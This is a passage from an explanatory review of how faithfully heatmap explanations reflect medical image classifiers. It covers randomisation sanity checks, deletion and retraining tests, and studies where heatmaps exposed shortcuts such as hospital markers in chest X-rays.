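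Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, tried to keep the exact sum while letting patches exchange information, as they do in a vision transformer. SAP-ViT gives each patch a weight at the last layer and adds up the results:

class score = constant + sum over patches of (patch weight × patch's evidence for the class)

A penalty during training pushes the network to put most of the weight on a few patches. SAP-ViT was more accurate than an ordinary vision transformer on all four datasets in the study. On breast ultrasound, for instance, SAP-ViT's accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary transformer, and on pneumonia X-rays it was 90.9%, compared with 88.8%.

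The sum is exact only for the patches at the last layer. There, each patch contains information from elsewhere in the image, so its position no longer shows where the evidence came from. Zhang and colleagues trained another network to estimate the source, and they describe the result as approximate. The final heatmap also starts from patch weights that are the same for every class, so it cannot show separately what supports a benign diagnosis and what supports a malignant one.

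Zhang and colleagues tested faithfulness by revealing an image patch by patch in the heatmap's order, then removing patches in the same order. They subtracted the second confidence score from the first, so a higher result is better. SAP-ViT averaged 0.216 over the four datasets, and LIME came next with 0.143. On pneumonia X-rays, however, SAP-ViT scored 0.130, behind LIME (0.248), Grad-CAM (0.187) and attention rollout (0.136), which traces how a transformer's layers combine patches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that favouring a few patches works better for compact tumours than for disease spread across the lungs.

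The comparison mixes the effect of the heatmap method with that of the network, because LIME and the other added methods were applied to the ordinary transformer, while SAP-ViT's heatmaps came from SAP-ViT itself. If a network relies on a few patches, its output may change more when they are removed, even if its heatmap is no more faithful. The study did not compare the heatmaps with outlines of lesions.

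### Diseases without an outline

For some diseases, no expert could draw a reference outline. Alzheimer's disease, for example, shrinks tissue across much of the brain, in a pattern that varies between patients. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, looked for another standard. They trained a network on MRI scans to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and it reached 88% accuracy on the test set. They then explained its output with LRP's positive-only rule.

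They used a brain atlas, a standard map that divides the brain into named regions, instead of outlines. They added up the relevance in each region, but large regions had high totals just because of their size. They therefore also divided each total by the region's volume, and separately by the average for healthy people. High values appeared in the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's disease is known to damage.

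They then compared the heatmaps with hippocampus size. Among correctly identified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus had more relevance there in the LRP heatmaps, with a correlation of −0.56. This weakened to −0.36 when the LRP rule gave more weight to negative contributions. For guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, the correlation was 0.10 and not significant.

This is better evidence than a heatmap that merely looks right, but it could also be explained by conservation, the rule that LRP's relevance adds up to the output score. A patient with a higher Alzheimer's score therefore has more total relevance across the brain. If patients with smaller hippocampi also get higher scores, their hippocampal relevance could rise even if the heatmap spread relevance evenly. Conservation could also explain why healthy people had little relevance for Alzheimer's disease, since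 their Alzheimer's scores were low. Comparing the hippocampus's share of each patient's total relevance would remove this effect.

Böhle and colleagues also show two patients whom the network identified with more than 90% confidence. Relevance was concentrated in the temporal lobe for one and largely in frontal areas for the other. The difference might reflect subtypes of the disease, which other research has described, or it might be an artefact of the network or of LRP. The researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth to settle which explanation is right, and that a heatmap does not show whether the network responded to shrinkage, shape or something else in the region. They propose removing the apparently important regions and retraining the network to test whether those regions are needed to recognise the disease. However, the retrained network might use different evidence from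 the original.

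## Randomised models, altered scans and deleted patches: does the map follow the model?

Comparing a heatmap with an expert's outline cannot show whether the heatmap reflects how the network makes its prediction, so researchers test this faithfulness by changing the network or the image. They randomise the network's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, or alter a scan to see whether the heatmap and the prediction change together. They also delete the regions that the heatmap ranks highest and measure how far the prediction score falls.

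### Scrambling the weights

Everything a network learns in training is in its weights and other adjustable numbers. If a heatmap looks the same after someone replaces these with random values, it cannot be showing anything the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built a test on this idea. They randomised a trained network layer by layer, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also randomised individual layers while leaving the rest intact. Their largest network was Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, which they randomised in 17 stages.

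Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as random values replaced the learned weights. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every rectifier during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also hardly changed.

This seems to conflict with the user study by Selvaraju and colleagues, in which Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people pick the better of two networks. However, the networks had different designs, and Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map can reflect a network's design even if it does not depend on the weights.

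Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the problem to edges. In a network that slides a single 3×3 filter over an image, applies a rectifier and adds up the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area these units are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same everywhere, but it changes at an edge because the pattern of active units changes there. The gradient map will therefore show the edges in a picture whether the filter is random or trained. They also ran an ordinary edge detector, which involves no training and no classifier, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps. On a chest X-ray, the strongest edges include the ribs, the diaphragm and the border of the heart, so an edge map could easily be mistaken for a sensible explanation.

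Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input were harder to judge. Their maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird's shape after several stages of randomisation. When the researchers ranked pixels by the size of their scores and ignored the signs, the rankings before and after randomisation were still similar. When they included the signs, the correlation between the rankings fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

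Suppose, for example, that an image has three pixels with values 9, 3 and 0, and the trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 4.5, −1.2 and 0. With random gradients of −0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, the products are −2.7, 2.1 and 0. An overlay that shows only the size of each product ranks the pixels in the same order both times, because the image's brightness dominates, while one that also shows the sign reverses the order. The same concern applies to LRP's basic rule, which gives the same products in networks of rectifiers.

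In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of the weights, then trained networks until they exceeded 95% accuracy on the training images, which is possible only by memorising the labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed clearly from those of a properly trained network, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. The researchers point out that if a heatmap stays the same when a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it doesn't explain the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

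### The same test on chest X-rays

Adebayo later joined a team of radiology researchers who applied the weight test to medical images. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used two public collections of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images for pneumothorax and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. They judged eight heatmap methods by four criteria:

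- **Localisation:** the heatmap should match the expert's outline or box better than an average of all the outlines or boxes in the other images.
- **Sensitivity to weights:** the heatmap should change when the network's weights become random.
- **Repeatability:** two networks of the same design, trained separately, should give similar heatmaps for the same image.
- **Reproducibility:** two networks of different designs should also give similar heatmaps.

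For the last three criteria, Arun and colleagues measured how alike two heatmaps were with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. For the weight test, they set a limit equal to the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of heatmaps from the trained network, each pair showing two different X-rays. To pass, a method's heatmap for the random network had to resemble the original less than two patients' heatmaps resemble each other on average.

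The table gives the similarity after the team randomised the whole network, followed by the limit. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. XRAI divides the image into regions and ranks them by their integrated gradients.

| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 / 0.239, fail | 0.173 / 0.200, pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 / 0.314, fail | 0.253 / 0.315, pass |
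| Integrated gradients | 0.306 / 0.239, fail | 0.230 / 0.212, fail |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.567 / 0.501, fail | 0.324 / 0.600, pass |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 / 0.435, pass | 0.369 / 0.542, pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 / 0.631, fail | 0.723 / 0.646, fail |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 / 0.359, pass | 0.234 / 0.299, pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 / 0.627, pass | 0.494 / 0.564, pass |

Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on pneumothorax by 0.005 and guided backpropagation by 0.004, while the gradient failed by 0.011. These margins are small enough that a slightly different sample of 50 pairs could have reversed any of the three results.

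Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed both times, although they were the two clear failures in the original study. For guided backpropagation, similarity fell below the limit only when the team randomised the final layer in the sequence, the one nearest the image. Arun and colleagues treat this as a weakness even though the method formally passed. They also cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation, as one would expect if people prefer a crisp picture of the anatomy.

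Every method failed at least one of the four criteria. Only XRAI passed on localisation, and it did so on both collections, but it failed the weight test on both. It builds its heatmap from regions it finds in the image, so much of the heatmap's shape may be the same whatever the network has learned.

XRAI also had the highest repeatability and reproducibility, and the same explanation may apply. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 on both, because it produces the same picture for every network. Two networks can also reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. High similarity between networks is therefore reassuring only if tests have already shown that the method responds to the weights. On pneumothorax, only two methods reached a similarity of 0.5 between networks of the same design, and none did between networks of different designs.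 On pneumonia, four methods reached it between networks of the same design and three between networks of different designs.

If the user wants to know where disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend training a separate network to locate it. Such networks located disease better than all eight heatmap methods. This is sensible advice for finding a lesion, but a second network's outline doesn't explain why the first network made its diagnosis.

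### What a pass is worth

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of such a test depends on the images and the task as well as on the heatmap method. In its tests, each image contained more than one object. One network learned to name the digit, another learned to name the shape, and a third had random weights. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for the random network, so this version of the test gives no reason to prefer either method. When a photograph contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both show that object's outline, which makes a method look less sensitive to the model than it is.

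The choice of similarity measure matters too. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high under randomisation as that of the two guided methods, yet they passed Grad-CAM and failed the guided methods. A coarse, smooth map can keep a high SSIM even if its bright area moves. This is one reason to set a separate limit for each method, as Arun and colleagues did. However, chest X-rays share a layout, so heatmaps of two patients may be fairly similar to begin with.

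The test is also easy to pass. A program that used a network's weights to generate a pattern of random dots would pass, because any change to the weights would give a new pattern. Grad-CAM generally passes, despite the averaging error that Draelos and Carin found in some networks. The test also compares a trained network with one whose weights have been randomised. A radiologist is more likely to need a heatmap that distinguishes between two trained networks, one that uses the lungs and one that relies on something irrelevant.

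A clear failure is more informative than a pass because it rules out the method for uses that depend on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed their test as a check to run before using a method, not as a verdict on the methods they tried.

### Scans altered to separate the heatmap from the prediction

A heatmap may depend on the model's weights in general but not follow the prediction from one scan to the next. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024; not the team that built SAP-ViT) tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and XRAI, by making small changes to scans. They used 191,229 chest X-rays from CheXpert and 7,022 brain MRI images.

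*Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023), a summary of the study, describes two kinds of altered scan. For the first, a program searched for small changes that would alter the prediction. A sensitive heatmap method's map should change as well. For the second, it searched for changes that would alter the heatmap. A robust method's map should change greatly only when the prediction has changed too.

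For each scan, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the prediction and the heatmap had each changed. This divergence compares two sets of proportions and equals zero when they are identical and, on its usual scale, 1 when they do not overlap. For example, if a predicted probability of disease falls from 90% to 50%, the divergence is about 0.15. The prediction–saliency correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two changes over many scans. A value of 1 means that the heatmap changes in exact proportion to the prediction, and a value near zero means that the size of one change is almost no help in predicting the size of the other.

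On the chest X-rays, the best method had a correlation of only 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25). At a correlation of 0.25, a straight-line relationship with the prediction accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much the heatmap changed.

The changes were hard to see. Two radiologists tried to identify the altered images in 270 pairs of X-rays, and fewer than 44.8% of their answers were correct. Guessing would have given 50% if they only had to choose one image from each pair. A radiologist could not be expected to notice that such a scan was unusual and so distrust the heatmap.

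Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its internal workings. Their alterations to X-rays lowered the prototype's AUROC by 8.6% but left its heatmaps unaffected, so users could not have detected the decline from the heatmaps.

A heatmap can be correct even if it stays the same when the model's score changes. If an alteration halves the contribution of every region, the score halves too, but the relative importance of the regions stays the same, and so does the overlay after the usual rescaling. Cases like this could explain some of the weak correlation. They are still a problem in the clinic, because the radiologist sees only the rescaled overlay and may take it as a sign that the prediction is sound.

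The altered scans also came from a deliberate search for failures. Heatmaps may correspond more closely to predictions on ordinary scans, so the low correlations should not be read as failure rates in a hospital. They do show that a heatmap can stop corresponding to the prediction without any visible sign.

Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, avoid the question of whether a heatmap follows the prediction by calculating the prediction's sensitivity directly. For a network that chooses between two diagnoses, let *p* be the probability of the first, and let *g* be the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores. For a very small change δ to the image,

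change in the predicted probabilities ≈ ½ × p(1 − p) × (g·δ)²

where the left side is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the same small change matters about 25 times less to a confident prediction. The method splits the image into a component that lies along the sensitive directions and a remainder. Sengupta and Anastasio warn that the first component is not a map of the anatomy that matters, and the formula holds only for tiny changes. It answers a narrower question than a heatmap does, but its relationship to the output is exact in the limit.

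### Deleting what the heatmap marks

Deletion is the most common test of faithfulness. Samek and colleagues' early experiment on photographs was a version of it. Suppose a scan has four patches and a network is 90% confident that it shows disease. A program deletes the patches one at a time, first in the heatmap's order and then in a random order, and records the confidence after each step:

| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
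|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap's order | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Researchers usually summarise each row by the area under its curve. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so it adds a quarter of the average of the confidence values before and after it. The area is 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375 for the heatmap's order and 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.7 + 0.45 + 0.2) = 0.55 for the random order. Both rows start and end at the same values, but confidence falls sooner in the heatmap's order, so its area is smaller. An insertion test instead restores patches to an empty image, highest-ranked first, so a larger area is better.

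The program has to replace a deleted patch with something, such as a black square. The objection of Sundararajan and colleagues applies here too, since the network's score may drop only because the image has become unfamiliar. In a chest X-ray, a black square could even look like air and raise the network's predicted probability of a pneumothorax.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. A network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly fell to 0.5% accuracy when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the object was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it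 had not been trained on such images.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then train a new network from scratch on the damaged images. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. The team tested deletion levels from 10% to 90% on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each condition.

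Three basic methods, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, did no better than a random choice of pixels and often did worse, although they had appeared to work in the version without retraining. SmoothGrad was no better, but two related methods that use the squares or the variance of the noisy maps, instead of their average, did much better than random.

A drawback of retraining is that the test no longer examines the network being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that accuracy may not fall if other pixels carry the same information. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia only from the left lung in patients who have it in both. A faithful heatmap would mark the left lung. A network retrained on scans without that lung can learn to use the right one and do just as well, so the faithful heatmap would score badly. This is a serious limitation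 for medical use, because disease often leaves several related signs in a scan. A fall in accuracy after retraining is good evidence that the deleted pixels were informative, but the lack of a fall is hard to interpret.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw, which is that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the answer. For example, a network may have to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the program deletes pixels on that side. The retrained network can then solve the task from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

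To see whether this happens in practice, Rong and colleagues trained networks on the shapes of the deleted areas alone, with no image content. On a collection of small photographs in ten classes, these networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks given the complete photographs.

To fix this, they fill each hole so that the network cannot easily detect it. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four that share a side and 1/12 for the four at the corners. If the side neighbours are all 0.6 and the corner neighbours are all 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that the network cannot learn to recognise the averages.

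This made the tests agree much more closely. A good heatmap should do well whether the program deletes the most important pixels first or the least important first. The rankings of eight methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01 with a fixed filling colour and 0.61 with the new filling. When the program deleted the most important pixels first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues concluded that researchers could skip the retraining, and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". ROAD takes about 1% of ROAR's computing time, and it avoids the main objection to ROAR because it examines the original network.

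However, tests can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) reports a shared bias towards blurred heatmaps. Blurring heatmaps slightly before testing improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, even though blurring uses no information about the network and so cannot make a heatmap more faithful.

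This appears to be because one large hole destroys more information than many small ones. Song and colleagues deleted half of each bird photograph. Retrained networks were still right 71% of the time when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% of the time when they formed a single, randomly placed rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that a network can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them.

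Deletion tests may therefore favour coarse heatmaps over detailed ones, regardless of which are more faithful. Blurring had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. Song and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of each heatmap's smoothness beside its score rather than giving up the tests. A random baseline made of blocks instead of scattered pixels would also make the comparison fairer.

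### Four ways to delete a patch from a breast scan

The filling matters just as much in medical images. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study from September 2026, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen ran the same deletion test with four ways of removing a patch. They trained a vision transformer on a public collection of 1,022 single-breast scans to distinguish healthy breasts, benign lesions and cancers. The network analyses each scan slice by slice, then combines the slices.

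Three of the methods fill the deleted patch with a new value: one far darker than anything in the test scans ("black"), one far brighter ("white"), or the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the deleted patches out of the transformer's comparisons between patches, so the network makes its prediction without them.

The table shows the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three diagnoses. Lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout uses gradients to make the result of attention rollout specific to one diagnosis.

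| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM scored only slightly better than the random order, at 0.347 against 0.355, and the confidence intervals overlap. HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored much better than the random order, at 0.336 against 0.512. A researcher who used only black patches could have concluded that none of these heatmaps was useful.

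Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between the four methods, so almost all of the difference came from the random order, whose score rose from 0.355 to 0.512. Black patches seem to ruin the prediction wherever they fall, so the order of deletion makes little difference. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural appearance of the filled scans and regard attention masking as the most principled choice. The network may not have seen scans with missing patches in training either, but its confidence falls much less under random deletion when attention masking is used, which suggests that masking disturbs it less.

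The preference for coarse heatmaps could explain part of Grad-CAM's lead. In Poolpol and colleagues' example of a cancer, Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than those of the other methods that explain a particular diagnosis, and the random order deletes scattered patches. But this preference is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because Gradient Attention Rollout tied with Grad-CAM under attention masking even though its map of that cancer was less diffuse.

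The ranking among the best methods was less stable than their lead over random. Grad-CAM was ahead when the program replaced deleted patches with white or the darkest value in the scan, and slightly ahead in the insertion test. Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions, which cover the regions a reader would notice most.

Much of the advantage also depended on tying the heatmap to one diagnosis. Poolpol and colleagues made a version of Grad-CAM that averages the maps for all three diagnoses, and its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. This version also handles negative gradients differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. Still, it suggests that a difference between a heatmap for "cancer" and one not tied to any diagnosis may not reflect the quality of the method.

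The network classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly and detected only 53% of the cancers, although its AUROC for cancer was better, at 0.81. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this weak performance does not undermine their result, because a heatmap should reflect what a network does even when the network is wrong.

This argument is sound about the black patches, since a test that can hardly distinguish Grad-CAM from chance on one network is unsafe to use unchecked on another. It gives less support to the ranking of the heatmap methods. A stronger network might rely on smaller or more consistent signs of disease, and Poolpol and colleagues say they do not know whether the ranking would hold for such a network. Attention masking also works only for transformers. The convolutional networks behind most of the chest X-ray results have no patches to leave out, so anyone who runs a deletion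 test on them still has to decide what to put in place of the deleted pixels.

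## Hospital markers and image insets: can a heatmap expose a shortcut?

A network can do well on a test by relying on a cue that has nothing to do with the disease, called a shortcut. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut that works in training also works in testing. Heatmaps have exposed several shortcuts that test accuracy had not revealed, and these discoveries are the best argument for using heatmaps.

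Researchers also call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing their faces.

### A source tag on horse photographs

The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image's local patterns as a long list of numbers. Both recognised horses with high accuracy. LRP heatmaps for the neural network marked the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier mostly marked the lower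 left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a line of text there crediting the source, and nobody had noticed that these source tags appeared mainly on horse photographs.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the photographs. The Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The researchers got the idea of editing the tag from the heatmap, but the results prove that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, whether or not LRP is reliable.

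### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Medical collections can contain much stronger shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH, so anyone who could tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart could predict pneumonia fairly well. The team trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from each.

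A program can score well on these X-rays by identifying only the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays from these two hospitals came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. A random image with pneumonia then outranks a random image without it about 73% of the time. The two images come from the same hospital another 25% of the time, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

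Their pneumonia network, trained on images from both hospitals, had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined. The AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the combined score must therefore have come from telling the hospitals apart, which doesn't help when all the images come from one hospital. On images from Indiana, the AUROC was 0.815. The team also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A tenfold difference improved performance on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

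Heatmaps played a small part in this study. The team made class activation maps on a 7×7 grid for the network that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, not for the one that detected pneumonia. Such maps can show where an X-ray contains information about the hospital, but not whether the pneumonia network used it. Because so many cells indicated the NIH, the researchers had to subtract each map's average before details such as the letter marking the patient's left or right side stood out.

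In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) applied heatmaps to the disease classifier itself. They copied several early COVID-19 detectors by taking the positive and negative X-rays from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

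The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. To test whether the markers affected the output, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between positive and negative images. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the output significantly more than swapping the random patches did. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

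The researchers conclude that hospitals should not deploy such models without explainable AI. The swaps support the narrower claim that heatmaps are useful for spotting possible shortcuts if someone can then test them by editing the images.

### Planted biases in pathology slides

In the pathology study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues created biases on purpose to see whether LRP heatmaps would show them. They replaced a square of 5×5 pixels in the top left corner of every cancer image with a single colour close to that of the stained tissue. The square covered 0.06% of the image and was sometimes barely visible. A network trained on these images reached 100% accuracy on test images altered in the same way. Its heatmaps marked the square, and a single heatmap was enough to see the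 problem. Hägele and colleagues recommend fine-grained maps for detecting such biases, because one cell of a Grad-CAM grid would be many times larger than the square.

The second bias came from the labels in a breast cancer dataset. Each of the 2,116 images was labelled by the cell at its centre, whatever other cells it contained. Heatmaps showed that a network trained on the full images had learned to concentrate on the centre. Ordinary test images could not have exposed this bias because they were labelled the same way. When the team trained on random crops instead, the relevance spread out and the AUROC for finding individual cancer cells rose by 5%.

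For the third bias, the researchers left dead tissue out of the training images for a melanoma classifier. The heatmaps then showed evidence for cancer in half of the dead regions that a pathologist had outlined. Unlike in the other two cases, the classifier was also wrong, so a pathologist could have noticed the error without a heatmap. The heatmap also showed which tissue had caused the error.

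These experiments show that LRP can display a shortcut to people who know it is there. They do not measure how often someone would find one without being told it was there.

### Why some shortcuts stay hidden

The tag, the side markers and the coloured square are all small and obviously unrelated to the label. A shortcut without these properties is much harder to find on a heatmap.

Suppose a 14×14 heatmap divides a pneumonia score of 4 among its 196 cells. Signs of disease in the lungs contribute 2, spread evenly over 20 cells, so each of those cells gets 0.1. A shortcut contributes the other 2. If the shortcut is a hospital marker inside one cell, that cell gets 2 and is 20 times as bright as any lung cell. If the shortcut is the scanner's contrast, which affects the whole image evenly, it adds about 0.01 to every cell. The lung cells then have 0.11 and the others 0.01, so the overlay looks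 like a sensible map of pneumonia even though half of the score comes from the scanner.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called "detectives", that were trained to recognise specific image properties and then tested on whether they could separate COVID-19 X-rays from the rest. In COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label. Three collections curated by medical professionals did not have this problem. The method needs no heatmap, but someone has to decide in advance which properties to check.

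A patient's sex is similarly hard to see on an overlay. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex reliably in both of their collections. If COVID-19 is more common in one sex in the training data, a network can use sex as a shortcut, which may even keep working at another hospital. The heatmap might mark parts of the chest that differ between men and women, but it would not show that the network was using them to recognise sex.

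A shortcut can also appear in the same part of the image as the disease. If a hospital used a portable scanner for its sickest patients and the scanner left a grainy texture in the lungs, a network that relied on the texture would produce a heatmap highlighting the lungs, as would one that relied on signs of pneumonia.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both visible and spread-out shortcuts. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For some networks, they added one of three cues to the training images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background.

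They classed a network as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes changed more than 85% of its predictions to the cue's class. For a sound network, this figure had to be below 10% for every cue. They then used SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests, to compare each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the cue. These are the averages for hand X-rays:

| Method | Network relies on tag | Network ignores tag | Network relies on blur |
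|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

Adebayo and colleagues treat similarity scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. By that standard, every method highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but none reliably highlighted the blur.

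In the middle column, heatmaps for networks that ignored the tag still looked a good deal like the ideal map, so an engineer could reject a sound network because its map had a bright tag. Guided backpropagation had the highest score in each of the first two columns, which fits its tendency to highlight edges regardless of what the network has learned. The index may exaggerate the effect, because the ideal map for a small tag is dark almost everywhere and any mostly dark map will resemble it to some degree.

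Someone who does not know about the tag may also never look at an image that has one, and a heatmap cannot mark a tag that is not in the picture. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and sound networks on clean images. In the test with hand X-rays and the tag, the similarity between the maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but by their own scale the lower figures mean that the two networks' maps did look different. This difference is of little practical use, because an auditor normally has no sound network for comparison, and a strange map of a clean hand does not point to a tag that is absent from the image.

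The researchers also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 when participants saw no explanation. It was 3 when they saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps seem to have made participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

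Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. The researchers had warned this group about the shortcuts and given it TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with dogs, but they would still have to think of the right concept.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a way to compare all types of explanation methods on this task.

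### Better maps without better networks

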